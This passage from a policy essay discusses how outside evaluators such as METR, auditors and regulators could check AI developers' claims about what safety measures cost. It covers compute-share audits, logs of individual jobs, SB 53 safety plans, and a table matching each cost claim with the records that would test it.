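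This secrecy is a bigger problem for cost claims than for most others, because the sensitive records are the ones a checker needs. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share. The terms of access are improving, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR of another part of the company's August report. The reviewers saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

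METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Even an evaluator who sees everything has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Deep access narrowed the range of answers, but METR's staff still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. At those rates, Anthropic would make as much progress during a six-week delay as it once made in eight to 18 weeks.

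### Auditors and regulators

Auditors could check routine figures more often than an embedded research team could. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish their compute shares every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and that an outside auditor verify them. Each report would describe about 30 projects that the developer had not counted as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute used by projects in this category had gone to capability research, the 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If the share was 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%, so the auditor would need several reports. The auditor would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be harder than finding it.

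Such audits need logs of individual jobs. Anthropic has said that it does not assess its compute by individual workload, so an auditor who doubted its estimate that safety work takes 6% of research compute couldn't simply reclassify the doubtful jobs and recalculate. Dean and Larsen also want companies to record idle chips, which would help an estimator see when safety work had displaced no other work.

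One proposal is for developers to publish their estimates of a safety measure's cost in documents where misreporting can be punished, starting with the safety plans that SB 53 requires and later including financial reports. This would make it harder for a company to give different figures to different audiences. The company could still make generous assumptions about what it would have done without the measure, because a law can't easily punish a wrong guess about that.

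Regulators have an advantage over evaluators whom a company invites in, because they can demand records that the company would prefer to withhold and compare records from several developers. They would need that comparison to estimate the cost of developers adopting a measure together. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. But regulators have often relied on industry for their cost data, and a government office may not employ anyone who could tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment. The office could hire evaluators such as METR to read the records.

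### Records that would settle a dispute

Companies could make most cost claims checkable by keeping a few records from the start.

| Claim | Records that would test it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A test delayed the launch by six weeks | The launch plan saved before the decision, and the date each task ended | Chips or product work would have held up the launch anyway |
| Safety work displaced important research | Logs of each job, and the list of jobs waiting for chips | The chips would have stood idle or run minor jobs |
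| A filter made the model worse | Both versions' answers to the same questions | The loss is too small to distinguish from chance, or the filter can be adjusted |
| Caution cost $200 million in sales | Notes that sales staff made when each customer left | Many customers left because of price |
| Outside testers are too expensive | Invoices, and the hours that staff spent helping them | Staff would have done most of that work anyway |

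The company could show the records to an evaluator instead of publishing them. The evaluator would publish only the result, such as "a delay of one to three weeks", which would be much less useful to a rival than the training schedule. The company could also agree to release the schedule a year later, when rivals would have less use for it.
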